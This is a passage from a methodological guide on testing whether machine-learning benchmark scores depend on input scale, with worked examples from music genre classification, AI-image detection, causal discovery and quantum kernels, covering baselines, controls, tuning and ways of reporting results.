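The formula assumes that the items are independent. If a benchmark has six questions about each picture, one illegible picture can spoil all six answers, so the interval will usually be too narrow. The evaluator should then average the change over the questions for each picture and treat each picture as one item.

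#### Showing that scale has no effect

A non-significant drop does not prove that a score is independent of scale, because the test may have had too few items to detect a change. The evaluator should decide beforehand how large a change would matter, then check whether the whole 95% confidence interval for the change lies within that limit. If 10 of 500 items become wrong and another 10 become right, the interval is −1.8 to 1.8 points, which rules out an average change of 2 points. With the same proportions on 100 items, the interval is −3.9 to 3.9 points, so a change of 3 points remains possible.

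Even the larger test shows only that the average is stable, since 20 items still changed between right and wrong. Both the average and the number of items that changed are worth reporting, because someone who needs an answer about a particular image may care more about the second.

### Step 4: Run a scale-only baseline

Unlike a sweep, which tests the system, a scale-only baseline tests the benchmark. The evaluator gives the baseline only the suspected clue, such as each recording's loudness or each column's variance, and scores it the same way as the real systems. Sortnregress, which orders variables by variance, is such a baseline for causal discovery.

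Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016), in *Analysing Scattering-based Music Content Analysis Systems*, did the same for GTZAN, a collection of 1,000 recordings in ten genres. They trained a decision tree using only sound below 20 Hz, which people can't hear. It identified the genre in 60.4% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. It scored almost as well as the system in the paper that introduced GTZAN.

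The decision tree's accuracy fell to 22.5% after repeated and distorted recordings were removed and each artist's work was kept in either the training or the test set. Much of what it had learned probably helped it recognize particular recordings or artists rather than genres, so a baseline can score highly partly because of how the data was split.

A high baseline score shows that the clue is available, but not that any particular system uses it. The clue may still be present when the score is low, because a more flexible baseline might find it. It also helps to compare the baseline with the best guessing strategy. In Sturm and Flexer's ballroom data, choosing among the eight styles at random gives an accuracy of about 12%, but always choosing the most common one gives 16%.

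### Step 5: Remove the clue and compare the rankings

The next step is to remove the scale information and see whether the systems' ranking stays the same. In the 2016 study, Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues filtered out sound below 20 Hz from the test recordings and scored the trained classifiers again. They checked that they could not hear a difference between the filtered and original recordings. Each classifier used a different set of features, mostly from the scattering transform, which summarises how sound varies over time and frequency.

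| Features | Original recordings | Inaudible sound removed |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering over time, two layers | 88.0% | 50.8% |
| Scattering over time and frequency | 87.2% | 62.4% |
| The same, with adaptive filters | 85.6% | 64.8% |
| Scattering over time, three layers | 83.6% | 64.8% |
| Scattering over time, one layer | 79.2% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary spectrogram | 78.0% | 39.2% |

The first system drops to fourth place. With about 250 test recordings, the original 4.4-point lead over the three-layer system could easily be chance, but the later 14-point gap is much harder to explain that way.

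Unfamiliar input may have caused part of these drops, because the classifiers had never received recordings without inaudible sound. The drops therefore do not measure exactly how much each system relied on genre clues in that sound. On the cleaned split, the decision tree scored only 22.5% using inaudible sound, yet filtering that sound out reduced the one-layer system's score from 55.0% to 22.4%. Unfamiliar input probably explains part of that fall. Retraining on filtered recordings would show how well each system can do with audible sound alone.

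In the 2019 study, Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues trained 3,840 classifiers by combining 12 feature sets, eight learning methods and 40 samples of training data. Filtering reduced the average recall of scattering-based systems by 41% to 57%, depending on the feature set, but by less than 4% for each of the other feature sets. Three of the four scattering sets fell from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The small effect on the other features suggests that the filter did not damage the audible music.

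Removing scale can also discard legitimate information or create new difficulties, such as the unequal noise variances in standardised causal data. An evaluator who finds a large drop in score should try a second way of removing scale before attributing the drop to the systems.

### Step 6: Tune the scale for every method

If a researcher tunes the input scale for only one method, the comparison partly measures the tuning, as with quantum kernels. The same problem can arise with any setting whose effect depends on the scale of the data.

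Zhou and Wang tested a detector of AI-generated images that adds random noise to an image and measures how much a neural network's features change. The features of real photographs are supposed to change less. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and the detector had a setting for the standard deviation of the noise. The competing reconstruction method with AlexNet had an AUROC of 74.0%.

| Noise level | AUROC of the noise detector |
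|---|---|
| 0.01 | 79.3% |
| 0.05 | 69.1% |
| 0.1 | 61.4% |
| 0.3 | 36.1% |

The noise detector beats its rival at a noise level of 0.01 and loses at 0.05. At 0.3 it does worse than guessing, because at that level many fakes change less than real photographs do. If someone loaded the same images with pixel values from 0 to 255, a noise level of 0.05 would add almost no noise. These figures come from the test images, so choosing 0.01 for its result would overstate the detector's performance. A fair comparison would choose the noise level on separate images and also tune the rival.

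Giving every algorithm the same number of tuning trials can take a lot of compute. Ferdous and Gani gave most causal discovery algorithms 30 trials to find good settings, but gave two slow ones, including DYNOTEARS, only five. DYNOTEARS scored highest on raw data despite having fewer trials. Ferdous and Gani chose the settings on simulated series that they did not use for the final scores, but they did so using the true causal graph, which a real user would not have. They describe the resulting scores as optimistic.

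The number of trials can differ between methods, as long as each method has a fair chance of being tested at a suitable input scale. Bhalgami tried only six settings for a tree ensemble, far fewer than for the quantum kernels, but a tree ensemble doesn't need its input scale tuned.

### Step 7: Add two controls

A positive control is a test case with a known result that the procedure must find. For a scale sweep, the evaluator can build a classifier that uses only loudness and check that its score changes across the sweep. If the score stays flat, some other step is probably normalising the volume, and a flat result for the real system would not show that its score is independent of input scale.

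A positive control can become too weak to be useful. Bhalgami created one by labelling data according to the sign of a simulated quantum measurement. The average size of that measurement fell from 0.399 with two features to 0.049 with eight. A fixed cutoff on that size would have kept 58.6% of random points with two features and none with eight. Bhalgami instead took the most extreme points from a fixed pool, which kept the control usable. But the quantum kernels' advantage on it still almost disappeared at eight features, so the control is less informative there.

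In the second control, the evaluator shuffles the labels at random, trains the system again and checks that its accuracy is no better than guessing. A higher accuracy suggests that information about the test labels has leaked into training, for example because someone selected features using the whole dataset. With a small test set, accuracy can also be higher by luck. If two classes are equally common, guessing on 50 items gives an accuracy between about 36% and 64% in 95% of cases, so repeating the shuffle many times is better than relying on one.

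Shuffling the labels doesn't detect preprocessing that takes its statistics from the test data, though Bhalgami uses it to guard against this. Computing a mean or a maximum doesn't involve labels, so the shuffled labels would remain unpredictable and accuracy would stay at chance even with the leak. Checking the code, or running the preprocessing without the test data, is a better safeguard.

The shuffled-label control does not detect scale shortcuts. If every recording with singing is loud, shuffling the labels breaks the link between loudness and the singing label, so accuracy falls to chance, as expected, even if the system was relying on loudness. Finding that link requires the scale-only baseline.

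### Choosing a response

Once an evaluator has found that a score depends on scale, there are three main ways to respond.

| Response | What it achieves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fix one preprocessing standard | New scores are comparable | Someone must rescore old systems, and the results apply to one scale |
| Use an invariant metric | Irrelevant changes to the output's scale no longer affect the score | The metric can't penalise errors of scale |
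| Report several scales | Readers learn where each system works | More computing, and possibly no single winner |

A fixed standard, such as a common loudness, takes the least work to run. But any choice of scale may favour some systems, and users whose data have a different scale may get different results. Epoch AI describes a similar trade-off for the software that operates AI agents. A shared setup is usually enough to compare models, but measuring the best that current systems can do requires leading products, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

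An invariant metric fixes the problem only if the metric causes it. It can't remove clues from the data. If two classes of images are compressed differently, for example, the benchmark's builders have to match the compression across both classes.

Reporting scores at several scales gives the most information. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* recommends giving a range of scores over reasonable versions of the test rather than a single number. Zhou and Wang recommend reporting results both with and without matched compression when the two disagree. The evaluator should choose the scales beforehand, because otherwise a developer can publish only the most flattering scores.

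Testing images at additional scales may require little extra computation. If computation is proportional to the number of pixels, adding half and quarter resolution to a full-resolution run increases it by 1/4 + 1/16, or about 31%. Testing a training method, however, requires a complete new training run for each additional scale.

Several scores can still support a decision if the user knows how often each scale occurs. Suppose two systems have the following accuracies:

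| | Full resolution | Half resolution |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 60% |
| System B | 75% | 72% |

If a share p of the images arrive at full resolution, A's expected accuracy is 60 + 20p per cent and B's is 72 + 3p per cent. System A is better only if p is above 12/17, or about 71%. A benchmark that used only full-resolution images would rank A above B, even though B is better for people who mostly have small images.

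A system that relies on scale may also be good enough for a particular purpose. In *On horses in MIR*, a 2014 post to a music research forum, Sturm writes that the usefulness of a "horse" depends on what people need it for. A company sorting recordings from one studio, where singers are always louder than instruments, could use loudness as a clue. It would need to keep checking that this pattern holds, since a new sound engineer could make the system suddenly fail.
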